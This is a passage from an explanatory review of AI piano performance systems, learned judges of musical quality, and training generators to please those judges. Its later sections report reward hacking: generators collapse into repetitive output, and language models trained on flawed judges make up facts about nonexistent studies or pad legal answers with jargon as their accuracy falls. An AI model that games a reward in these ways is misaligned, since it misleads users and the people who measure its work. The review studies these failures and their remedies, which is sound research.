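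For the live round, the composer Hayeon Bang wrote a set of variations on a Korean folk song, in the styles of Bach, Mozart, Chopin and Rachmaninoff. Entrants had 48 hours to produce a performance, and eight did so. A computer-controlled piano in a concert hall played seven of them. The eighth, by Contin-U, was an audio recording, because that system produces sound directly. The piano also played a performance that the pianist Hyeyoon Cho had recorded on it after seven hours of practice. Forty-eight audience members rated what they heard and tried to identify the human performance.

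| Entry | How it works | Online round | Live round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director Musices | Stockholm rules for timing, trained model for loudness | 4.33 | 3.06 |
| VirtuosoNet | Network with a variational autoencoder | 3.54 | 3.62 |
| Midihum | Decision trees for loudness, timing largely as written | 3.32 | 2.90 |
| ElegantAIPianist | Transformer with composer styles | 3.19 | 2.08 |
| Contin-U | Transformer that turns images of the score into sound | 3.00 | 2.90 |
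| YQX+ | Flow matching | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| ScorePerLockNAR | Transformer with templates, timing largely as written | 2.53 | 2.52 |
| RenConnoisseur | Rules about phrases and melodic contour | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| CueFreeExpressPedal | Several transformers, using only basic note data | 2.31 | did not take part |
| Hyeyoon Cho | Human pianist | did not take part | 4.40 |

Cho's score was well above every system's, and 36 of the 48 listeners (75%) identified her, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine performances. Director Musices' 4.33 can't be compared directly with her 4.40, because the scores come from different rounds, with different music and raters. When the same people rated both on the same piece, she scored more than a point higher.

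The human won much more clearly here than in the test by You and colleagues. Pianist Transformer did not enter RenCon, and it may be better than the systems that did. But RenCon was also a harder test. The piece was new and had 94 bars in four styles, so a system had many more chances to do something no pianist would. Nearly half of the audience were performers, and most were researchers.

### Did the rules beat the networks?

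A program with roots in the 1970s won the online round and came second in the live one, ahead of every system that first appeared in 2025. The entry combined rules with machine learning, so its success cannot be credited to Frydén's ear alone. It used only one of the Stockholm rules, phrase arch, and only for timing. A model that Jones and Friberg had trained on the averages of their 20 pianists set the loudness. That model uses 48 features of the score, some of which are Stockholm rules, and explains about 61% of the variation in average loudness in melodies it was not trained on.

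The learned part may have mattered more. Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings with several measurements of each performance. Loudness showed the clearest relationship, with performances that varied more in velocity tending to get higher ratings. Variation in tempo was related to the ratings more weakly and less consistently. The analysis covered at most eight performances, including Cho's, so a single unusual entry could change the result. DExter shows that greater variation in loudness does not always sound better.

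Two systems that hardly changed the written timing did surprisingly well. In the live round, Midihum scored 2.90 and ScorePerLockNAR 2.52, while ElegantAIPianist and YQX+, which varied the tempo, scored 2.08 and 1.79. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a steady tempo is acceptable and may be better than badly chosen rubato. YQX+ finished last even though it used flow matching to avoid averaging interpretations. Committing to one interpretation helps only if the system has learned which interpretations are good, and a bad choice will sound worse than a cautious one. This may also be why Director Musices did well, since its smooth tempo curves and averaged loudness are unlikely to produce anything strange.

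The change of winner between the rounds is harder to interpret. VirtuosoNet's score rose from 3.54 to 3.62, while every other system's fell. The scores of the eight systems in both rounds fell by half a point on average, perhaps because listeners could now compare them with a pianist, and Director Musices's fell by 1.27. If ratings of a single performance had a standard deviation of about one point, the sampling error in the gap between the top two systems would be roughly 0.3 online and 0.2 live. The actual gaps were 0.79 and 0.56, so a different group of similar listeners would probably have chosen the same winners.

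The choice of music is a larger source of uncertainty. For the online round, entrants chose some of the music and had nearly three months to prepare it. The live round used a single piece, which they had two days to prepare. Such a short time would particularly disadvantage a program like Director Musices, whose user has to mark the phrases by hand.

Playback could also have affected the live scores. The same velocity produces different loudness on different pianos, which has caused trouble at RenCon since it began. Most teams could not try their files on the concert instrument, so the organisers adjusted the velocities by ear. They changed the overall level and how steeply loudness rose with velocity. The second adjustment alters the spread of loudness, which seemed to matter most. They also added some pedal to performances that had none. Director Musices was so quiet at first that they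 played it twice. The second hearing may have helped its score by making the performance more familiar, or hurt it by making the audience think of it as the faulty one.

Developers of the leading entries helped write the report on the contest. Anders Friberg developed Director Musices, and Dasaem Jeong and Taegyun Kwon developed VirtuosoNet. There is little sign that this influenced the scores. The audience did not know which system was playing, and two of the report's other authors had helped to develop YQX+, which came last in the live round.

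A system's reputation can depend heavily on what its developers compare it with. CueFreeExpressPedal came last of the nine entries online, though Worrall and colleagues had presented it as an improvement on professional music software, and their listening studies supported this. The standard tool in that software, a "humanize" function, makes random changes to timing and loudness, so a system could outperform it and still do worse than the other entries.

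RenCon's results are best read as a comparison of particular entries on particular music. They show that a well-chosen rule and a modest trained model can compete with much larger networks, and that a network design from 2019 can beat newer ones. They don't show how the best current system would do, because Pianist Transformer was not entered. The organisers hope to continue the contest and have suggested letting entrants first hear their files on a simulation of the concert piano.

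### A robot pianist and three kinds of listener

*Expressive Robotic Pianist* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that these results depend on who is listening. The researchers trained a mechanical hand to play a digital piano by trial and error, rewarding it for pressing the right keys, moving its fingers as a pianist would, and striking each key at the right speed. The task was mainly physical, because the target speeds came from a human pianist's recording of Beethoven's *Für Elise* and the robot copied that interpretation instead of choosing its own.

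Liang and colleagues asked 125 people to rank four audio excerpts of the piece. Two were played by human pianists, one by the robot, and one by the same robot without the training in expression. The listeners were 24 trained pianists, 64 people with some general piano education and 37 with no training.

The trained pianists ranked both humans significantly above the expressive robot. The other two groups' rankings showed no significant difference between the robot and either human. The trained pianists were the smallest group, and small groups often miss real differences, so the pianists were probably hearing something the others missed.

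Their standard seems to have been quite demanding. The robot's velocities differed from the human recording by an average of about 11 on the 127-point scale, compared with 15.5 for the version without training in expression. Unlike that version, it reproduced the crescendo at the start of the excerpt. But its rough loudness level (soft, moderately soft, moderately loud or loud) matched the recording on only half of the notes, so an expert still had plenty to object to.

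The experiment used one excerpt of one very familiar piece, so it cannot show how often trained listeners would hear such a difference. But it is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a machine plays as well as a person, because if Liang and colleagues had recruited only untrained listeners, they would have found no significant difference between the robot and the pianists.

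## Models trained to rate piano playing

Recruiting listeners for every new version of a piano-playing system is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to train *learned judges*, which are models that predict human ratings or comparisons. Training a learned judge requires examples of these ratings or comparisons, which the recordings used to train VirtuosoNet and Pianist Transformer do not include.

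### Nineteen qualities in eight bars

PercePiano is a collection of 1,202 eight-bar segments of classical piano playing, rated for 19 perceptual qualities, including timing, brightness of tone, clarity of pedalling, dynamic range, energy and sophistication. *Audio Foundation Models Outperform Symbolic Representations for Piano Performance Evaluation* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that an average of 53 crowdworkers rated each segment. That would require 1.2 million ratings, so 53 may be the number of raters in the whole project. They were probably not ordinary crowdworkers, because PercePiano seems to have grown out of the work described in Seoul National University's *Piano performance analysis, evaluation, and explanation*, which used crowdsourcing but recruited "qualified music experts".

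Few of the 19 qualities measure how good a performance is. A bright tone is no better than a dark one, and heavy pedalling can suit or ruin a performance depending on the music. A model that predicted all 19 perfectly would describe a performance much as listeners do, but someone would still have to decide whether the performance was good.

### Turning the notes back into sound

Jai Dhiman, an independent researcher, compared two ways of predicting these ratings. The first was PercePiano's baseline, a network trained only on the rated segments. It takes note data as input, which covers each note's start, end and velocity, as well as the pedal. The baseline reached an R² of 0.347 in Dhiman's reproduction.

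For the second, Dhiman fed the same note data into Pianoteq, a program that simulates a piano, and gave the resulting audio to a model called MuQ. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *MuQ*) had trained it on more than 160,000 hours of music without ratings. They replaced parts of each recording's spectrum with noise and had the network predict a coded version of what was missing. Dhiman left MuQ unchanged, averaged its outputs over each clip, and trained a small two-layer network to turn the average into 19 scores. On pieces kept out of training, this reached an R² of 0.537. It beat the note-reading network on all 19 qualities, with the largest gains for brightness and timing.

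The synthesised sound can't contain anything about the performance that the note data lack, because Pianoteq computes one from the other. Therefore

best possible R² from the audio ≤ best possible R² from the notes

But this compares the best possible predictors, and 1,202 examples are far too few to find them. Suppose raters call the pedalling unclear when neighbouring notes ring on together. In the note data, this appears as a C at 1.0 seconds, a D at 1.5 seconds and a pedal reading of 90. A network trained from scratch has to learn from the ratings that this combination produces a blurred sound, and that the same pattern with an F and a G two octaves higher does too. In the audio, the two notes can be heard overlapping. MuQ has probably learned what overlapping notes sound like, because that would help it fill in missing music. The small network then only has to connect the overlap with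 low marks for clarity.

Dhiman's comparison changes both the form of the data and the amount of pretraining, so it cannot show which mattered more. MuQ's first four layers, which are closest to the raw sound, gave 0.438 alone, about half of the total gain. Turning notes into sound may therefore explain a good part of the gain, though those layers were pretrained too. No one has yet run the comparison with a model pretrained on note data, such as Pianist Transformer. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that pretraining helps a great deal when ratings are scarce, whether or not audio is the better format.

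### The piece or the playing?

Dhiman also ran the trained judge on 631 recordings of 206 pieces, each played by more than one pianist. The predicted scores for the same piece hardly varied between pianists, with an average standard deviation of 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In another check, on 508 pieces, the predictions had a correlation of 0.623 with the difficulty of the pieces. The difficulty levels come from music exam syllabuses (Ramoneda, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Piano Syllabus Dataset*). Dhiman presents the correlation as evidence that the model has learned something musically meaningful. One would also expect it from a model that judges the piece more than the performance.

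Such a model can still have a high R², because

variance of ratings = variance between pieces + variance between performances of the same piece

If 60% of the variance in ratings were between pieces, a model that gave every performance its piece's average rating would have an R² of 0.6, higher than Dhiman's, even though it could not tell apart two pianists playing the same piece. Testing on new pieces, as Dhiman did, makes this harder but does not rule it out, because a model can recognise that an unfamiliar passage is slow, quiet and low, and give it the marks that such passages usually get.

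The evidence for this reading is suggestive but incomplete. Dhiman doesn't report how much the scores varied from piece to piece. If the standard deviation between pieces was 0.10, differences between pianists made up only 4% of the variance in scores (0.02² / (0.02² + 0.10²)). If it was 0.02, the same as between pianists, they made up half. The pianists were all highly skilled, so their playing may have differed less than a student's differs from a teacher's. The correlation with difficulty also has other possible explanations. Better pianists tend to play harder pieces, and human raters may themselves find hard music more sophisticated, in which case the model is reproducing their ratings accurately.

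Ratings of some qualities should depend on the piece. A lullaby, for example, should score low for energy whoever plays it. The model's predictions varied least between pianists for energy (0.011) and most for dynamic range (0.027), which is roughly the order one would hope for. But Dhiman accepts that the model captures the piece more strongly than the performer, and that this may limit its use for comparing performers.

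A direct test would have people rate several performances of each piece. Researchers could then subtract each piece's average from both the ratings and the predictions, and calculate R² on what is left. A model whose predictions depend only on the piece would score zero. Collecting such data is feasible. For *On Perceived Emotion in Expressive Piano Performance* (2021), 29 students rated each of 288 recordings, made by six pianists who each played the same 48 pieces. The students rated emotion, but the same design would work for quality.

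A judge can also be tested without new ratings of quality, by giving it playing that is known to be inexpressive and checking whether its scores drop. *Gangqinpu* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a different model, a classifier that sorts piano files into four categories, including "high quality" and "corrupted". Experts had labelled 93 performances as non-expressive, and the classifier put 76 of them in the "high quality" category. This is not really a malfunction, because its developers designed it to sort files by general quality. But it would be a poor tool for choosing between interpretations, since it mostly fails to distinguish inexpressive playing from expressive playing.

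### Beginners, virtuosos and competitors

The same ambiguity affects models that rank pianists by skill. Zhang, Liang and Dixon (2024), in *From Audio Encoders to Piano Judges*, collected about 1,700 recordings by beginners, advanced students and famous pianists, and trained models to pick the more skilled of two players from different levels. The best model was right 93.6% of the time. However, beginners play easier pieces and record them at home, so a model could do well by recognising the repertoire or the microphone. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and on their project page they leave a comparison on shared repertoire to future work.

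The researchers then tested the models on 137 contestants in the 2015 International Chopin Piano Competition, who were all highly skilled and all played Chopin. The models had to predict which of two pianists got further, using only their preliminary rounds. The best accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. This may overstate the models' ability, because it was the highest of 14 results, the lowest of which was 42%. The model that achieved it had been one of the weakest at telling beginners from virtuosos.

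The 18 contestants this model ranked highest all passed the preliminary round. But it placed the eventual winner, Seong-Jin Cho, near the bottom, with 39 wins in 272 comparisons. Cho's playing in the later rounds and his stage presence may have influenced the jury, but the model had access to neither.

Two years later, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAJEPPA*, reported almost the same accuracy, 59.7%, on 130 of these performances. They had tried to address the lack of variety in the data by collecting nearly 4,000 recordings that range from children's practice to concerts, often with the same piece at several levels. They started from a model pretrained on about 60,000 hours of piano note data, which got 47.5% of the Chopin pairs right. They then compared three further-trained versions of it, each with one more training goal than the last:

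- Training it to match each score with its performance gave 53.7%.
- Also training it to place performances by players of similar skill close together, even when the pieces differed, raised this to 58.7%.
- Also training it to recognise two excerpts from the same performance gave 59.7%.

Matching scores with performances added about six percentage points, and information about players' skill added another five. However, accuracy varied by eight or nine points between test runs, so the ordering could easily be due to chance. The two papers also used different test procedures. Neither gives much reason to think that a model can yet rank excellent pianists.

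### Teachers listening to scales

NeuroPiano, the dataset behind *How does the teacher rate?*, comes closer to isolating execution, because the students all played from the same set of six technical exercises, such as scales, arpeggios and octaves. It has 104 recordings by 39 advanced students. Forty-five professional pianists answered 12 questions about the playing, giving a written comment and a rating from 1 to 6 for each. Up to three pianists answered each question about a recording.

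The researchers counted ratings no more than two points apart as rough agreement. About 65% of the answers met this standard for most questions, but only 50% did for dynamics and legato (smoothly connected notes). The teachers hardly ever gave identical ratings.

A two-point margin is generous on a six-point scale. If the teachers had rated at random, with each of the six ratings equally likely, 67% of pairs and 39% of trios would have agreed, or about 55% across the mix of pairs and trios in the data. The real ratings clustered around 2 and 5, which probably makes chance agreement somewhat rarer. Even so, the teachers agreed only modestly more often than chance on most questions, and perhaps no more often on dynamics and legato.

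The researchers then trained simple models to predict the average rating from measurements of the sound or of the transcribed notes. The table compares the best model for each question with a constant guess of the average rating in the training data. Errors are in points on the six-point scale.

| Question | Answers | Error of constant guess | Error of best model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
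| Are the hands balanced? | 31 | 1.35 | 1.09 | 19% |
| Are the note values uniform? | 91 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 14% |
| How clean is the attack? | 95 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 12% |
| Do the hands play together? | 29 | 1.57 | 1.38 | 12% |
| Is the rhythm correct? | 94 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 9% |
| Are the lines connected? | 90 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 9% |
| Is the tempo constant? | 88 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 6% |
| Is there a sense of tonality? | 95 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 3% |
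| How solid is the sound? | 90 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 2% |
| Is the change in dynamics natural? | 89 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1% |
| Is the legato even? | 52 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0% |

Overall, the models reduced the average error from 1.24 points to 1.15. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the researchers picked the best of several models for each question and first discarded answers on which teachers differed by more than three points. The largest reduction was for the balance between the hands, but that figure is based on only 31 answers. Even for the steadiness of the tempo, which can be checked with a stopwatch, the error fell by only 6%. The models failed on dynamics and legato, where the teachers disagreed most. The teachers' ratings may have been too inconsistent to predict, or the measurements may have missed what the teachers heard. Having the same teachers rate the recordings twice would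 help to show which explanation is right.

Later models appear to do better, but the comparison is rough. *LLaQo* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) connects a language model to an audio model and was trained on about 130 hours of recordings with questions and answers. It answers in words as well as numbers, and its ratings on half of NeuroPiano were off by an average of 0.97 points. MAJEPPA combines the ratings into one score per recording and had an average error of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.192 for the best other model its developers tried. Neither paper gives the error from always guessing the same score, so it is unclear how much of the teachers' standard either model learned.

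### Crowds, experts and averages

Whether a crowd can replace experts depends on how fine the differences are. All three groups of listeners ranked the robot pianist trained in expression above the version without that training, so untrained listeners were adequate for that comparison. But only the trained pianists reliably heard that the version trained in expression fell short of the human players. In *Expert and novice evaluations of piano performances* (Jiang, 2023), piano instructors and novice players evaluated 83 performances. The points of technique that novices missed most often were concrete ones that software could measure. If that holds more widely, a crowd supported by measurements could handle much of the technical assessment, leaving experts to rate what software can't measure.

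Averaging over many raters removes most of the random error, which raises the highest R² a model can reach, and most of the effect of personal taste. Suppose an individual's ratings have a variance of 4, of which 1 is opinion shared by everyone, 1 is the rater's own taste, and 2 is random. In an average of 53 raters, the last two together shrink to 3/53, and shared opinion makes up 95% of the variance. With ten raters it makes up 77%. But shared opinion is only 25% of the variance in any one person's ratings, so a model that predicted the average perfectly would be a poor guide to what a particular teacher thinks. For the same reason, Dhiman's R² of 0.537 cannot be compared with the 9% to 18% of variance that Repp could explain, because Repp was predicting individual judges' ratings.

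Seoul National University's *Data Description for Music Project* reports that separating raters by background, to account for differences between them, worked less well than pooling them anonymously. The team used the peak of the rating distribution, roughly the most common rating, as the correct answer for each segment, and found that the mean also worked well. The two differ most when raters split into groups. If 30 people give a heavily pedalled passage a 6 and 23 give it a 2, the mean is 4.3, which nobody chose, while the peak is 6, which ignores the 23 low ratings. A model trained on either number cannot learn that listeners disagreed about the passage.

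## A piano generator trained to please a learned judge

Researchers can use a learned judge to train another model as well as to evaluate it. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) did this with piano music at KTH, where Frydén had once tuned performance rules by ear. Its generator chooses the notes as well as their timing and loudness, so the experiment tests whether training with a learned judge can make a model's piano music more enjoyable overall. It can't show how much of any improvement came from better playing rather than better composition.

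### An earlier attempt with 300,000 choices

In *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind had already used people's preferences to train MusicLM, a system that turns a written description into music. Users of a public website typed a description, listened to two 20-second clips and could give a trophy to the one they preferred. Nobody told them what to listen for. The team used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model on 300,000 of these choices, but it predicted new choices correctly only 60% of the time. The researchers' own preferences also matched the users' in only 60% of a sample of 156 pairs.

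After training against this reward model, MusicLM produced music that raters preferred to the original system's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. A reward model can be wrong about many individual pairs and still be useful, because training combines its scores for thousands of clips. Errors in different directions largely cancel out, but errors that always favour the same thing remain.

The users' preferences are hard to explain. They chose the clip with the better automatic score for sound quality only 53.3% of the time, and the one that better matched their description 51.6% of the time. When the team trained reward models on clips of three to five seconds, accuracy fell from 60% to 56%, so users probably judged clips partly on qualities that take longer to hear. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) points out that the users' choices remain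 private, so other researchers cannot investigate further.

### Eight attempts at the same prompt

Jonason and colleagues at KTH used an existing judge, Audiobox Aesthetics, rather than collecting ratings for training. Tjandra, Wu and colleagues built it at Meta and described it in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025). It predicts how people would rate a clip from 1 to 10 for production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. The KTH team chose to raise the content enjoyment score.

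They began with a small generator trained on a large collection of piano files. Each step of the new training went as follows:

1. A program made eight prompts, each containing little more than a time signature and a tempo.
2. The generator wrote eight completions for each prompt, or 64 in all.
3. A synthesiser turned the first ten seconds of each completion into sound, using samples of a Yamaha grand piano.
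4. The judge gave each clip a score for enjoyment.
5. An algorithm compared each score with the others for the same prompt.
6. The algorithm adjusted the generator to make the better completions more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator.

The fifth step is what distinguishes this algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It converts each score into an *advantage*:

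advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here is an invented group with a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Completion | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| B | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| D | 5.9 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| E | 5.9 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| F | 5.8 | −0.2 | −0.50 |
| G | 5.7 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| H | 5.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 |

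Training would make the choices in A much more likely and those in H less likely. Every note in A, including any bad ones, gets the same advantage because the judge scores only the whole clip. A bad note should eventually become less likely, since it will also appear in clips that score poorly.

The formula in the *SMART* paper has a plus sign where it should have a minus. With a plus, A would get an advantage of 32 and H 28.75, so training would make all eight completions more likely. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the team used a standard software library for the algorithm. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025), which applies GRPO to songs, has the minus sign but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One reason to leave out the division is that it can amplify noise. If the scores in the table were ten times closer together, A would be only 0.08 points above the mean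 but would still get an advantage of 2.

The KTH team ran 200 steps, which took 50 minutes on one graphics card. The judge scored 12,800 clips in that time. A person would have needed about 36 hours to hear them all once.

### More notes and fewer pauses

The training raised the enjoyment score, and the other three scores rose with it. The tuned generator wrote more notes than the original, played several at once more often, and left hardly any beats empty. It also used more low notes and a wider range of pitches. Its playing was softer on average but varied more in loudness, whereas the original sometimes played a whole excerpt at a single loudness.

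Fourteen researchers from a university computer science department then rated ten-second excerpts for enjoyment on a 10-point scale, without knowing which generator had produced them. The original averaged 4.08, and the tuned generator scored 1.22 points higher (p = 0.002, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83). The improvement varied between listeners, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.87. If that variation follows a bell curve, about one in twelve similar listeners would prefer the original.

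This is good evidence that the judge's score led to music these listeners enjoyed more. However, the original generator left a lot of room for improvement. It produced silence for four of the prompts, and the team excluded the ratings for those prompts from the analysis. Jonason and colleagues suspect that listeners were responding to fewer pauses and more varied loudness. A judge could teach a generator to avoid long pauses and flat dynamics without being able to distinguish a good pianist from a great one. The listeners heard no human pianists, so the study cannot show how close 5.3 out of 10 is to the rating a professional performance would get.

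### The judge's blind spots

The judge often scored the tuned generator's excerpts higher than recordings by concert pianists. Jonason and colleagues take this as a sign of the judge's limitations, and its scores for other clips support that interpretation.

| Ten-second clip | Enjoyment | Usefulness | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopin waltz, Vladimir Ashkenazy | 7.60 | 7.92 | 7.50 |
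| Mozart sonata K. 545, Ingrid Haebler | 6.95 | 7.33 | 6.71 |
| Cage sonata for prepared piano | 5.96 | 7.80 | 7.75 |
| Silence | 3.24 | 6.45 | 6.74 |
| White noise | 2.37 | 4.65 | 4.79 |

Silence scores 6.45 for usefulness and slightly higher than Haebler's Mozart for production quality. The usefulness score probably depends heavily on how clean a recording sounds, and silence contains no hiss or distortion. Tjandra and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four ratings. On ordinary music recordings, the usefulness model's predictions correlated at 0.835 with people's usefulness ratings, and the production quality model's predictions correlated with those same ratings at 0.834. The enjoyment score, which the KTH team used, at least puts silence far below the pianists.

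But the enjoyment score also depends on the sound of the instrument. When the team played the same ten pieces through five sampled pianos, the average score ranged from 5.35 to 6.60. That 1.25-point range is almost twice the gap between Haebler's Mozart and Ashkenazy's Chopin. The piano they chose for training scored 6.53, so the generator may have outscored some concert pianists partly because its piano sounded cleaner than their recordings.

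The judge processes music ten seconds at a time, so it can't detect longer-range structure, such as whether a theme returns or a climax has been prepared. Training a generator on the judge's scores therefore doesn't reward it for getting these right. The listening test used excerpts of about the same length, so it would have missed these faults too.

Little is known about the people whose taste the judge learned and the generator was trained to satisfy. Meta used 158 raters from an outside company, three of whom rated each clip. They qualified by agreeing closely with experts about production quality and complexity, but were not tested this way on enjoyment. Tjandra and colleagues describe them as representing the general public, while *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) describes the same number of Meta raters as having audio-related backgrounds. Neither account gives their nationalities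 or musical training.

The judge also predicts an average rating, so a score of 6 for Cage doesn't show whether raters were lukewarm or divided. Training a generator to raise that average doesn't specifically reward music for the people who love Cage.

Within these limits, the judge is reasonably accurate. Its enjoyment scores correlated at 0.75 with people's ratings of ordinary music recordings. The correlation was 0.66 on a set of mostly computer-generated music, which Meta had left out of the training data. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that Audiobox Aesthetics picked the clip people preferred in 72% of comparisons in one set and 67% in another.

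### A thousand steps

To see what happens when training goes too far, Jonason and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps instead of 200, once with the drift penalty and once without. The enjoyment score rose further, but the outputs became much more alike. They showed this by averaging 1,000 outputs into a single chart of which notes were sounding when. Varied pieces would average to a blur, but the longer runs produced distinct patterns because many pieces had the same notes in the same places.

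This loss of variety follows from what the training rewards. The judge scores each clip separately, so it gives the thousandth copy of a piece the same score as the first. Only the drift penalty favours variety. The penalty measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from the original's, and a coefficient, β, sets how much this counts. Herremans and Roy give the best possible solution for this kind of training:

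new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

Imagine a generator that can write only three pieces, X, Y and Z, with scores of 6, 6.5 and 7.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Tuned, β = 0.25 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Tuned, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a penalty, the best strategy is to play Z every time, even though the judge rates Y only half a point lower. Half a point is well within the judge's margin of error, so the generator may have given up Y for nothing. (The KTH team used a β of 0.04, but GRPO rescales the scores, so that figure is not comparable with those in the table.)

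The listening test covered only the 200-step generator. It would probably not have revealed the loss of variety anyway, because someone who rates a few excerpts separately may enjoy all of them. The loss becomes obvious to someone who uses the generator every day.

### When a higher score stops meaning better work

Over-optimisation can also make each output worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the gap between the score and true quality grows predictably with more training.

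An imperfect judge does not always make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score. It is wrong about every item but ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. Random errors are more costly. If quality and the judge's errors each follow a bell curve and are unrelated, then choosing items with higher scores gives

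expected gain in quality = gain in score × (variance of quality / variance of scores)

If errors account for half the variance of the scores, half of any gain in score is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the errors raise the scores of something that makes the work worse, as when the reward model gave high scores to heavy pedalling because it connected the notes.

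Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in score is real for small language models, using two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off without falling much, which they attribute to the drift penalty.

Neither judge could check facts. Each rewarded a different substitute for correctness, so what the models learned depended on which judge had trained them. One judge favoured confident details, and the models trained on it made up facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in at least 97% of tests. The other favoured answers that looked diligent, and its models left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

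*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions whose answers got worse almost immediately. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Kim and colleagues trained a judge called TuneJury mostly on comparisons between computer-generated clips. It ranked four generators in the same order as listeners did, but it placed real music third out of five, while listeners placed it first. The researchers then had another generator produce 900 clips, and trained it on the 90 that TuneJury scored highest. The generator's average score rose from −0.26 to as much as 0.15, but its output moved further from a collection of real music. When they repeated the process over several rounds with gentler training,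 the score fell below where it had started. The researchers did not ask listeners about these clips, and music can differ from one collection without being worse. But a judge that underrates real music is poorly suited to detecting when a generator moves away from it.

### Drift penalties, early stopping and fresh judgements

A drift penalty adds little computation and usually helps, but it keeps the generator close to the original, including its faults. The KTH team's original generator sometimes produced silence, so the penalty does little to discourage silence. A stronger penalty also slows improvements that listeners would welcome.

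Stopping training early works only if someone knows when to stop, and the score being raised doesn't show when that is. Cideron and colleagues found that MusicLM began to over-optimise the user-preference score in under 2,000 steps. They chose which version to keep partly by listening to the music. They also had a warning from a second judge when they trained only on sound quality, because the user-preference model gave the music lower scores after 10,000 steps.

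A more thorough remedy is to collect new comparisons of what the generator now produces, since the judge wasn't trained on work like it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on language models over four rounds, with a larger reward model making the comparisons in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased, especially when they retrained the judge on the comparisons from every round rather than only the latest. But most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

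Wang and colleagues tried checking a random sample of outputs during training. They replaced the judge's score for these outputs with the one from the larger reward models, and subtracted a penalty if the judge's score was much too high. They compared each trained model's answers with those it gave before this training.

| Condition | Preferred to the original's answers |
|---|---|
| No checks | 66.6% |
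| 2% of outputs checked, large fines | 67.2% |
| 20% of outputs checked, small fines | 71.4% |
| No checks, penalty for long answers | 60.4% |
| No checks, lower of two judges' scores | 61.4% |

Frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones, and two popular fixes did worse than doing nothing. Training the judge on more comparisons also helped. In a separate test, models wrote 64 answers and kept the one the judge scored highest. The share of the apparent gain that was not real fell from 42% with a judge trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with one trained on 80,000.

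For music, people would have to do the checking. One listener could check a fifth of the KTH team's clips in about seven hours, which is manageable, but the training would no longer finish in 50 minutes. A single listener's ratings would also be much noisier than the larger reward models' scores.

Developers can also train on experts' choices without a separate judge. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), music experts ranked groups of four clips made from the same instructions. The developers took the pair with the widest gap from each group, which gave them about 2,000 pairs. They then trained the generator to make the preferred clip more likely than the rejected one. This leaves no learned score to exploit, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that such methods also degrade if training moves the model too far from the original.

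### Rewarding music that resembles real songs

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the loss of variety with GAPT, a method that uses a discriminator like the one in Peransformer. Their program plays chords to accompany a live melody, and must choose each chord before the note it accompanies is played. They first trained it to imitate songs, then used rewards from learned models of how well chords fit a melody. The program learned to score well by repeating a few simple chords, and a drift penalty was not enough to prevent this.

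They therefore trained a discriminator on the program's chord sequences and those in real songs. If D is the probability it gives to a sequence being real, the program gets an extra reward of

−log(1 − D)

An obviously artificial sequence, with D at 0.1, earns a reward of 0.11, while a convincing one, with D at 0.9, earns 2.30. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so if the program settles on a few chords, the discriminator can learn to recognise them and the reward disappears. Wu and colleagues update the discriminator only when the program has recently been earning a high enough reward, because the program learns nothing from a discriminator that always identifies its output as artificial.

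The table shows the results on melodies kept out of training. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained only to imitate songs | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Trained further, without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Trained further, with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
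| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

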